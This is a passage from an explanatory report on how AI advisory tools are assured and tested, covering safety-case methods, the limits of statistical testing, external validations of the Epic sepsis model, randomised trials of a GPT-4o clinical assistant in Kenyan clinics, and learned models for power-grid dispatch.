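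Data management, the third stage, covers the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for acute kidney failure for which 93.6% of the training records came from men, although hospitals would use it for both sexes. They also cite an eye-disease model that made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled the correct diagnoses by discussion instead of majority vote. The model had not changed, so part of its apparent error rate had come from the labels. The team divides its data into one set for development, one for the developers' own tests and a verification set that the developers never see.

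The fourth stage is model learning. Developers train several candidates, test them and record why they chose one, including how they balanced missed cases against false alarms. The fifth stage is verification, in which people independent of the developers try to make the model fail on the hidden data. They can sometimes also prove properties mathematically, but the proof may not cover what users care about. For example, a proof that tiny changes to an image's pixels will not alter the answer is little evidence of how well the model works in rain.

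In the last stage, deployment, the team connects the model to the rest of the system and tests the whole system in realistic scenarios. The team predicts the model's errors and designs the system to stay safe when they occur. It also has to monitor whether earlier assumptions still hold. A problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

A team using AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given and records their correctness as an assumption. Judging by the aircraft accidents, this is the assumption most likely to be wrong. The team could complete all six stages for a sepsis alert and never notice the eight-hour silence, because the silence is not a property of the model. An analysis such as STPA therefore has to come first. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) also criticises AMLAS for dealing mainly with development and having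 little software to support it. The first criticism is slightly harsh, because the last stage includes monitoring, although Hawkins and colleagues leave fuller guidance on operation to another document.

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a research model that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. The researchers defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure, and retrained the model with a penalty for each. In 984,269 data points from intensive care records, clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original model recommended 20,079 and the retrained model 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

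The study shows that developers can turn a named hazard into a constraint that changes a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model is safer than a doctor, because the counts come from the training data and cover only the four hazards that the team had penalised. By the team's definition, clinicians also acted unsafely in 53.7% of cases of very low blood pressure, but some may have had good reasons that the records do not contain. Festor and colleagues call the approach necessary but not sufficient.

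### A short safety case for a sepsis alert

Suppose that a hospital wants to support the claim that using an alert like COMPOSER in its emergency department will not delay treatment for sepsis. (A separate branch of the argument would have to cover needless antibiotics.) An outline might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The alert flags at least 80% of sepsis cases in this department, early enough to treat them | An independent team tests it on recent local records that the developers never saw | The records count as sepsis only the cases that doctors treated, so the test cannot reveal those that everyone missed |
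| Staff act on correct alerts in time and keep looking for sepsis when there is no alert | Simulated shifts with correct, false and missing alerts; response times from a supervised trial | Nurses come to treat the absence of an alert as an all-clear |
| The hospital notices when the alert is not working properly and falls back on its earlier procedures | Tests with missing and delayed laboratory results; regular reviews of missed cases | Staff read "indeterminate" as "low risk" |

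The doubt about the first claim is serious because the San Diego team's definition of sepsis depended partly on treatment, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would not count as a case. To check, the hospital could ask two doctors to read a random sample of records from patients who had neither an alert nor a sepsis diagnosis. If they found many missed cases, the 80% figure would be wrong and the argument would fail. If they found hardly any, the hospital could keep the doubt and its answer in the document so that later reviewers would not have to start again.

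Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between what a test measures and the useful claim that people draw from it. For example, a test may show that an alert flagged 80% of labelled cases in last year's records. The useful claim for the hospital is that the alert will flag 80% of next year's cases, which holds only if the labels are right and next year's patients resemble last year's.

### How much testing can prove

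If a tool's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence. For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000, and a claim of less than one in a million would need three million such trials. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about one in 630.

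This limit matters more for rare and serious failures, such as a switching plan that sets off a blackout or a score that uses another patient's results, than for ordinary accuracy. A few hundred patients are enough to reveal that a sepsis alert misses one case in five.

Trials are seldom independent. If 100 patients each stay for 30 hours, an hourly alert produces 3,000 scores, but the scores for any one patient are closely related. Together they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, which would support a limit of only 3%. A week of grid data from one heatwave covers 168 hours but may amount to only one independent trial. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images would be needed to estimate the sign detector's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points with 99.9% probability. That figure comes from a worst-case formula, and other methods might need fewer images,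 but a long video of a few airports would not supply that many independent ones.

Trials usually aren't representative either. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testers must draw them at random from the mix of situations in which the system will be used, and must have a reliable way to tell success from failure. Past grid data come mostly from calm days, but operators most need advice on unusual days. The calculation also assumes that the future will resemble the past, and a software update or a change in patients can make that assumption false.

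Testing alone cannot show that the most critical systems are safe enough. Airliners must have fewer than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating this by testing would take one aircraft more than 100,000 years. Manufacturers therefore rely mainly on a detailed understanding of the design. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are already 95% confident that a system contains no faults, a failure-free test supports a prediction covering about ten times the length of the test. Developers of learned models rarely understand the models' inner workings well enough to claim such confidence, so Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to place simpler, independently assured guards around the models.

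### Where AI assurance may go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby see three main ways AI assurance can fail: it may address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or leave its claims unclear to the people who depend on them. They write mainly about the safety policies of companies building the most advanced general-purpose models, but all three problems can affect advisory tools.

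The first often starts when developers draw the system boundary too narrowly and examine the algorithm without the people and procedures around it. General-purpose models make this worse because their developers do not know where customers will use them. A company that adds a language model to a sepsis alert has to do the hazard analysis itself, however thoroughly the model's developer has tested it. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component.

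On the second problem, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that random tests, robustness checks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) give very low confidence, and that developers cannot reach the standard of a critical system by doing more of these tests. The third problem is that users such as nurses and grid operators need to know when to trust a tool and what conditions that trust depends on, but a full safety case is far too long for them to read. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that evaluators write a short summary.

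Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025) work on safety at the Norwegian energy company Equinor. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, a paper for the ESREL safety conference, they report that energy companies introducing AI pay close attention to information security and civil rights but give little systematic attention to major accidents such as fires, explosions and large spills. They say this is because existing methods of accident analysis were not designed for AI and because AI specialists concentrate on other harms. They also criticise risk assessments that test a model in isolation and then rely on a human operator as the last barrier.

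Their evidence comes from a selective reading of the literature and experience in oil and gas, so it does not establish how common the gap is among electricity companies. Their remedy would still suit a control room. They start from a bow-tie diagram, which has the feared event in the middle, barriers to prevent it on the left, and barriers to limit the damage on the right. Analysts then ask how the AI tool might strengthen or weaken each barrier. For an overloaded power line, the barriers on the left might include an advisory tool, a simulator that checks its plans, and the operator. If the tool and the simulator use the same wrong forecast, both may show a bad plan as safe, and the operator will see two reassuring results that share one error.

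### The problem of confirmation bias

People who write a safety case usually want the system to go into service and set out to show that it is safe, so they may collect supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby, among the first to propose structured safety cases, name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance.

One proposal is to keep the safety case and make doubt a formal part of it. Anyone can attach a "defeater", a stated reason why a claim might be false, to any point in the argument. The team must then refute it or openly accept the remaining risk. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. They ask how much each piece of evidence adds to what they already believed and whether it would fit the opposite claim equally well. For example, few reported errors from a sepsis alert could mean that the alert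 is accurate or that nobody reports its errors.

Bloomfield and Rushby base this reply on long experience with critical systems, not on experiments that measure how much bias it removes. Written doubts plausibly help, since a reviewer can at least see which ones the team considered. But a team can fill a document with doubts that are easy to answer, so the benefit depends largely on independent reviewers with the expertise and authority to raise harder ones. Aircraft makers have to face such reviewers, but the makers of many advisory tools outside the medical device and high-risk AI rules do so only if the hospital or utility buying the tool insists on it.

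## Testing clinical advice on past records and in trials

Researchers can test a sepsis alert on old patient records before any patient depends on it. They run the model on each patient's data as it stood at the time, then compare the scores with what happened later. This shows how well the model predicts sepsis, but not whether patients fare better when staff see the alerts, because nobody treating those patients acted on one. To find that out, researchers need a prospective study, preferably one that randomly assigns the tool to some clinicians. Such studies are scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), a review of alerts in emergency care, found that only three of 11 studies had measured any effect on patients or their treatment.

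### What the accuracy figures mean

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk. Researchers usually measure it with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. For a sepsis model, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

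Calibration is the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies. If a model predicts a 10% risk of sepsis for each of 100 patients, about ten of them should develop it. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If it reported half of every patient's true risk, its ranking and AUROC would stay the same, but a doctor who relied on the percentages would always underestimate the danger. Calibration therefore matters more when clinicians see the predicted risk than when the software only compares a score with a threshold.

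Once a hospital has set a threshold, three more measures can be calculated. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who do not trigger one. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts in which the patient has sepsis.

Suppose that 70 of 1,000 hospital patients develop sepsis, and that an alert has a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. The results would look like this:

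| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 23 out of 181, or about 13%, so staff would have to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one case. Staff could infer very little from the absence of an alert, because a patient without one would still have a 5.7% chance of sepsis, compared with 7% for patients in general.

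The positive predictive value also depends on how common sepsis is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If only 2% of patients developed sepsis, the same alert would have a positive predictive value of just under 4%, even with unchanged sensitivity and specificity. Staff would have to assess about 26 flagged patients for each one who had sepsis. A hospital therefore can't assume that the share of alerts that are false will be the same on its own wards as at another hospital.

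### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018, Epic released a sepsis model that runs inside its patient record software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems were using in 2021. The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the patient's record to produce a score. The score ranges from 0 to 100, and the model updated it every 15 or 20 minutes. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic built and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

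A developer's own test can be too favourable, because the test patients often come from the same hospitals as the training data, with the same testing, recording and billing practices. In an external validation, researchers run the finished model on patients from elsewhere. For *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, it generated alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the specificity as 83% and the positive predictive value as 12%.

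The Michigan team also checked how often the model picked up something doctors had missed. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Since there were alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, staff would have had to follow up about 38 of these to find one such patient. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to the other 660 or so patients with sepsis whom the model flagged.

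Much of the gap between the two AUROC figures comes from different definitions. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals bill in different ways. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US public health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Epic disputed the study.

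Results were also poor outside that one hospital system, which alone would be a narrow basis for judging a product that hundreds of hospitals use. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments in Houston. The alert caught 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which are the hospitals that would have the most use for a working alert.

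### Predictions that follow the doctor

When a doctor suspects sepsis, they may order a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics. The order enters the patient's record, and a model that reads the record can raise its score in response. If the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis two hours later, an evaluator will count the raised score as a successful early prediction even though the doctor already suspected sepsis, a problem researchers call label leakage.

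Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the Epic model's accuracy came from such cases. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They calculated the model's accuracy three times using its highest score for each hospitalisation, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

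| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any order for antibiotics, fluids, lactate or blood cultures | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance. The restriction affected most patients, because in 84.8% of sepsis cases clinicians had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the definition. An evaluation that stops at the formal start of sepsis therefore includes many predictions made after a clinician had begun to act.

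One reasonable objection to the final figure is that a model has less to go on early in a hospital stay. When the first of these orders appeared, patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record, compared with 79 when they met the definition of sepsis. Kamran and colleagues tested this objection by building a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used mainly vital signs, nursing scores and patient history. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Early prediction is evidently harder for any model, but the Epic model's AUROC fell further, as one would expect if it had been relying on clinicians' orders, and its inputs did include antibiotics.

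A lactate test does not prove that a doctor suspected sepsis, so the strictest cutoff may discard some useful predictions. When the researchers instead counted all predictions made before the first antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was 0.55, which is slightly better than chance but probably too weak to guide anyone.

Many developers of sepsis models train them to predict Sepsis-3, a standard definition that combines suspected infection with a worsening organ-failure score. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. A model that warned four hours before the patient met Sepsis-3 would look successful in a test on past records, but its warning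 would come three hours after the average clinician wanted to start antibiotics. Sepsis is easier to recognise in a written case than on a busy ward, so the real gap may be smaller.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to the hospital's own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the scores it had produced in live use for 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old model, which ran in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

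The new model kept most of its improvement on the test that the first version had failed. When the researchers kept only predictions made before clinicians had ordered any antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures, its AUROC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. The model seems to detect signs of sepsis that clinicians have not yet acted on, typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours before they do.

The sepsis model still produces many false alarms. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that used the higher threshold when it needed the lower one would miss many more cases than it expected, and would not find out unless it checked the model against its own records.

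The reported sensitivity excludes some of the sickest patients. In the first hour after arrival, the model gives no reliable score until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis before then. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Detecting 60% of the remaining cases therefore means detecting about 42% of all cases.

Results also depend on whether researchers count patients or predictions. An evaluation by patient counts the model as correct if its score passes the threshold at any time before sepsis begins, and a patient who stays for a week has hundreds of scores. An evaluation by prediction judges each score separately, which is closer to the decision a nurse faces when an alert appears. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), a preprint from Tufts,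 calculated both for the new version. The AUROC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction, and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The AUROC fell less at the four health systems, to between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis in the next four hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

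Staff in the multicentre study could see the new model's alerts, which may have influenced which patients counted as sepsis cases, as with COMPOSER, the San Diego alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels, which suggests the effect was small. They did not study whether the model changed deaths or other outcomes. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

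### Why accurate alerts may not help patients

An accurate early alert helps a patient only if it changes what someone does and that change benefits the patient. A doctor may already have started treatment. Nurses may ignore the alert because the previous ten were false. The patient may have a form of sepsis that the usual antibiotics do not cure, or may recover without them. Each false alarm also takes staff away from other patients, and an AUROC does not account for any of these factors.

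Work on the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is probably the best-known attempt to measure an AI alert's effect on patients' survival. The developers trained the system on five years of records from three hospitals. At clinicians' request, the version at one hospital waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, which reduces false alarms but gives less warning. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* covers two years of use at five hospitals. TREWS generated 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Staff recorded an assessment of 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they assessed. That is well above the figures for the Epic model, but the comparison is loose because the teams defined and counted cases differently.

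Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at the same five hospitals, all flagged by TREWS before anyone gave them antibiotics. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjusting for severity of illness, they found that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These patients also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

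This was an observational study in which both groups had the alert but differed in how fast a clinician responded. A fast response may reflect a clearer case, a better-staffed ward or a more attentive doctor, each of which could improve survival without any software. The study might instead understate the benefit of a fast response if clinicians confirmed the most desperate cases first. The researchers could adjust only for differences that appeared in the records. Their result supports the view that acting quickly on a correct alert helps patients, but a hospital deciding whether to install TREWS needs to know how its patients would do without the alert, and the study had no group without it.

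The evidence on COMPOSER is a before-and-after comparison by Boussina and colleagues. The in-hospital death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after COMPOSER's introduction, but other changes in care over the same period could have contributed. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various kinds of alerts and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%), but found no clear difference in admissions to intensive care.

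The death rate among sepsis patients can also fall without any lives being saved. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis and 14 of them die. It then installs an alert, which leads doctors to diagnose another 20 patients with mild sepsis, all of whom would have recovered anyway. The death rate falls from 14% to 11.7%, a relative reduction of 17%, even though 14 patients still die. Researchers can avoid this error by counting deaths among all patients who arrive at the hospital, or by randomising and using a definition of sepsis that the alert cannot influence.

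The 2025 review of emergency alerts describes a randomised trial in Thailand, which found that a machine-learning alert sped up treatment. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under ordinary care. According to the review, two of its three outcome studies showed significant benefits to patients. These were the TREWS and COMPOSER studies, and neither was randomised.

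### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship, and who may have to treat anything from a rash to chest pain. In early 2025 Penda introduced AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points during a visit. The model checks the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment against local guidelines and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice that the officer can choose to open, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge but need not follow.

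*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to half the clinicians at each clinic, by a method the researchers consider equivalent to random allocation. Doctors who did not know which group a visit belonged to then rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool.

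Much of the effect depended on how Penda introduced the tool, which an evaluation of the model alone would not have measured. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Clinicians often left red warnings unresolved, at nearly the same rate as colleagues for whom the tool ran in shadow mode, without displaying its warnings. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the tool had become slow because so many people were using it at once, a problem that testing before launch had not revealed. Penda fixed the delay, appointed experienced users to coach others and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning then fell to 20%, from between 35% and 40%.

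The study's main weakness is that the raters judged notes and never saw the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and by the end of the study the notes of those using it had a median length of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who asked the right questions but didn't write down the answers might have looked careless. Some of the improvement, especially the 32% fall in history-taking errors, could therefore come from better record-keeping.

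The raters also disagreed a good deal about what counted as an error. When two doctors assessed the same visit, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Such disagreement usually makes a real difference harder to detect rather than creating a false one, so it is a less serious problem than the fuller notes. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

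Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. The answers of those who did may also have reflected satisfaction more than health, since patients who had received unsuitable medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only suitable ones.

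### A trial that measured patients' outcomes

A second study at Penda followed patients much more closely, losing contact with only 90 of the 9,691 it enrolled between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the study as one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes.

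Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, which is unusual in a randomised trial. This is probably because the clinics supplied different shares of each group's patients. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but under 9% of the controls, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. If treatment failed more often at the clinics that supplied more of the AI group, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is, and adjustment would correct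 this. That is a sound reason to prefer the adjusted figure, but the apparent benefit then depends on the statistical model. A larger trial with better balance between clinics would be more convincing.

As in the earlier study, expert reviewers rated the notes more highly when the clinician had used AI Consult. The odds that they would find the recorded diagnosis appropriate were about 70% higher, as were the odds for the treatment plan. Yet the trial found no clear difference in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Clinicians with the tool were slightly less likely to identify patients as at risk of diabetes. These results strengthen the suspicion that ratings of notes exaggerate the tool's effect on care.

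Clinicians' responses to the warnings may also help to explain the result. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The panel thought that most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. The trial found no serious harm from the tool, but it was not designed to measure how often clinicians would accept bad advice. That requires experiments that deliberately give them bad advice.

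Another possibility is that 14-day treatment failure is the wrong outcome to measure. Most of the patients had infections or fevers, and 98% did well without the tool, so even a large reduction in errors might prevent few failures, and rare discoveries would barely affect the total. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who listened to an infant's heart after a prompt from AI Consult and heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. A child like this might have seemed well for two weeks and counted as a success in either group. This case is a reason to follow some patients for longer, though it does not show that the tool improves health overall.

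### Whether every model needs a trial

The main argument for randomised trials is that other evidence has often misled people. Epic's model looked good in the developer's test but failed in other hospitals. Doctors who rated notes at Penda found large improvements, but a trial that followed patients could not confirm that the patients were healthier. Randomisation also deals with problems that no amount of past data can solve, because it creates a comparison group that differs only by chance.

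Developers can reply that models change faster than trials finish. AI Consult used GPT-4o throughout the trial. By July 2025, as the trial was ending, OpenAI had released three models that Korom and colleagues describe as better performing. The results did not appear until the summer of 2026, when a hospital would probably no longer choose GPT-4o. If the newer models give better advice, the disappointing result may no longer apply, and requiring a new trial for each model could keep a useful tool from patients for years.

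This objection is fair against testing every version, but weaker against trials in general. The Penda trial enrolled its patients in 12 weeks, and most of the delay came afterwards, in analysis and publication. Old models also stay in use for years. More than 100 organisations were still running Epic's first sepsis model seven years after its release and four years after the Michigan study. A trial at the start would have had plenty of time to influence them.

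A trial's size is a harder constraint than its speed. A trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, which is roughly the fall the adjusted estimate suggests. It would need more to allow for similarities between patients of the same clinician. Penda sees over 1,000 patients a day, so it could find enough, but following them all up would be the main expense. Trials of sepsis alerts need fewer patients to detect a similar relative benefit, because death is much more common in sepsis than treatment failure is in primary care.

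A sensible compromise would be to run a randomised trial when a hospital first introduces a type of tool. Many hospitals already roll out software in stages, and they can choose at random who gets it first, as Penda did. The trial would test the alert together with the screen, the training and the staff's response, and most of these stay the same when the developer replaces the model. For later versions, the hospital could compare the new model with the old one on recent records and in silent use, and rely on the original trial if the new alerts are at least as accurate and early, and no more frequent. The hospital would still need to check the model's performance as its patients changed. A new trial would be worthwhile when an update changes what clinicians are asked to do, for example if a tool that comments on the doctor's diagnosis begins to propose its own.

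## Testing advice for power grid operators

Grid engineers can calculate, fairly accurately, how current would have flowed under a different plan. Developers can therefore test an AI grid adviser on thousands of simulated days, including days when its advice causes a blackout, without cutting off any customers. This makes grid advice much easier to test than clinical advice, because doctors cannot find out how a patient would have fared under a different treatment. However, most of the published evidence still comes from simulated grids, and little of it comes from control rooms.

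### The dispatch problem

A dispatch plan sets the output of every generator. The best plan is the cheapest one that meets demand and keeps every line within its limit, even after a single failure. Let pᵢ be the output of generator i in megawatts, cᵢ its cost per megawatt-hour, dⱼ the demand at place j, fₗ the flow on line l and Fₗ that line's limit. The problem is then:

Minimise Σ cᵢ · pᵢ, subject to:

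1. Σ pᵢ = Σ dⱼ (supply equals demand, ignoring losses)
2. |fₗ| ≤ Fₗ for every line l
3. |fₗₖ| ≤ Fₗ for every line l that remains after the loss of any one component k

Each generator has a minimum and maximum output. The laws of physics determine the power flow on each line, so an operator can change the flows only by changing the generation, the demand or the layout of the grid. The N-1 rule makes the problem large because it requires checking the flow limits again for the loss of each line. A grid with 186 lines has 186 flow limits in normal operation, and the rule adds another 34,410.

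Suppose two parallel 100 MW lines connect a town that needs 150 MW to a generator that costs €20 per megawatt-hour. A second generator, next to the town, costs €50. With both lines working, the cheaper generator could supply the whole town. But if one line failed, the other would have to carry everything that generator produced, so N-1 security caps its output at 100 MW.

| Plan | Cheap generator | Costly generator | Cost per hour | Flow on the surviving line if one fails |
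|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan without N-1 | 150 MW | 0 MW | €3,000 | 150 MW |
| Cheapest secure plan | 100 MW | 50 MW | €4,500 | 100 MW |
| Model A's proposal | 105 MW | 45 MW | €4,350 | 105 MW |
| Model B's proposal | 95 MW | 55 MW | €4,650 | 95 MW |

Model A appears to save €150 an hour. Its plan also seems to leave ample spare capacity in normal operation, when each line carries only 52.5 MW. An overload appears only when an evaluator removes a line.

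For European operators, this problem usually starts from a plan the market has already made. According to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), the day-ahead market accounts for limits between price zones but ignores limits inside them. Germany and Luxembourg, for example, form a single zone despite serious internal bottlenecks. The transmission operators then have to remove the remaining overloads by switching, by paying generators to change their output (redispatch) or by arranging trades that offset the flow (countertrading).

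### Measuring cost and violations

The optimality gap is the percentage by which a model's plan costs more than the cheapest secure plan. Model B has a gap of 3.3%. Model A's gap of −3.3% should alarm an evaluator, because no secure plan can cost less than the cheapest one.

Evaluators therefore need to report constraint violations alongside cost. Model A's violation is 5 MW, or 5% of the line's limit. Over many cases, an evaluator can report the average violation, the largest violation and the share of plans with any violation. The average can be very misleading. If a model matches the best plan in 999 hours and proposes 105 MW in the next, its average violation is 0.005 MW and its average cost is slightly below the optimum.

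The danger of a 5 MW overload depends on how long it would last. A line takes time to heat up, so operators may accept Model A's plan if the costly generator can reliably add 5 MW before the surviving line gets too hot. The test would then have to cover how quickly the generator and staff respond, as well as the power flows.

### What learned models do

Conventional software can solve the two-line example instantly. It takes much longer on a large grid with the full alternating-current equations, thousands of possible failures and a choice of switch settings. Developers use learned models mainly to get a good answer faster.

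One approach is to solve many cases with conventional software and train a neural network to reproduce the answers. Given the demand at each location, the network returns generator outputs within a fraction of a second. However, small errors in these outputs can break a limit, because the cheapest plan often sits exactly on one. In the example, the right answer is 100 MW, and a network that is equally likely to be slightly high or slightly low will break the N-1 rule about half the time.

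Developers can penalise violations during training, use conventional software to repair the network's answer, or train the network with a stricter limit. A cap of 97 MW would leave some room for error and cost an extra €90 an hour. The added safety may be worth the money, but a developer who compared models only on cost would reject the stricter limit.

Switching needs a different method, since there may be no practical way to calculate the best answer for a neural network to copy. Reinforcement learning is one option, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and learns from the results. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a program that uses a modified version of AlphaZero, the algorithm DeepMind developed for board games. During training, the program searches a tree of possible switching sequences and updates its policy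 to favour the more promising ones.

When a line becomes congested, this program simulates both its best switching action and a separately calculated redispatch, and uses whichever lowers the heaviest line loading more. If neither is enough, it calculates a redispatch to accompany each of its five best switching actions and chooses from these combinations. An operator can also set a preference for one type of action. A fair test of such a tool has to compare it with good redispatch software, because an operator without the tool would redispatch rather than do nothing.

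### The Grid2Op competitions

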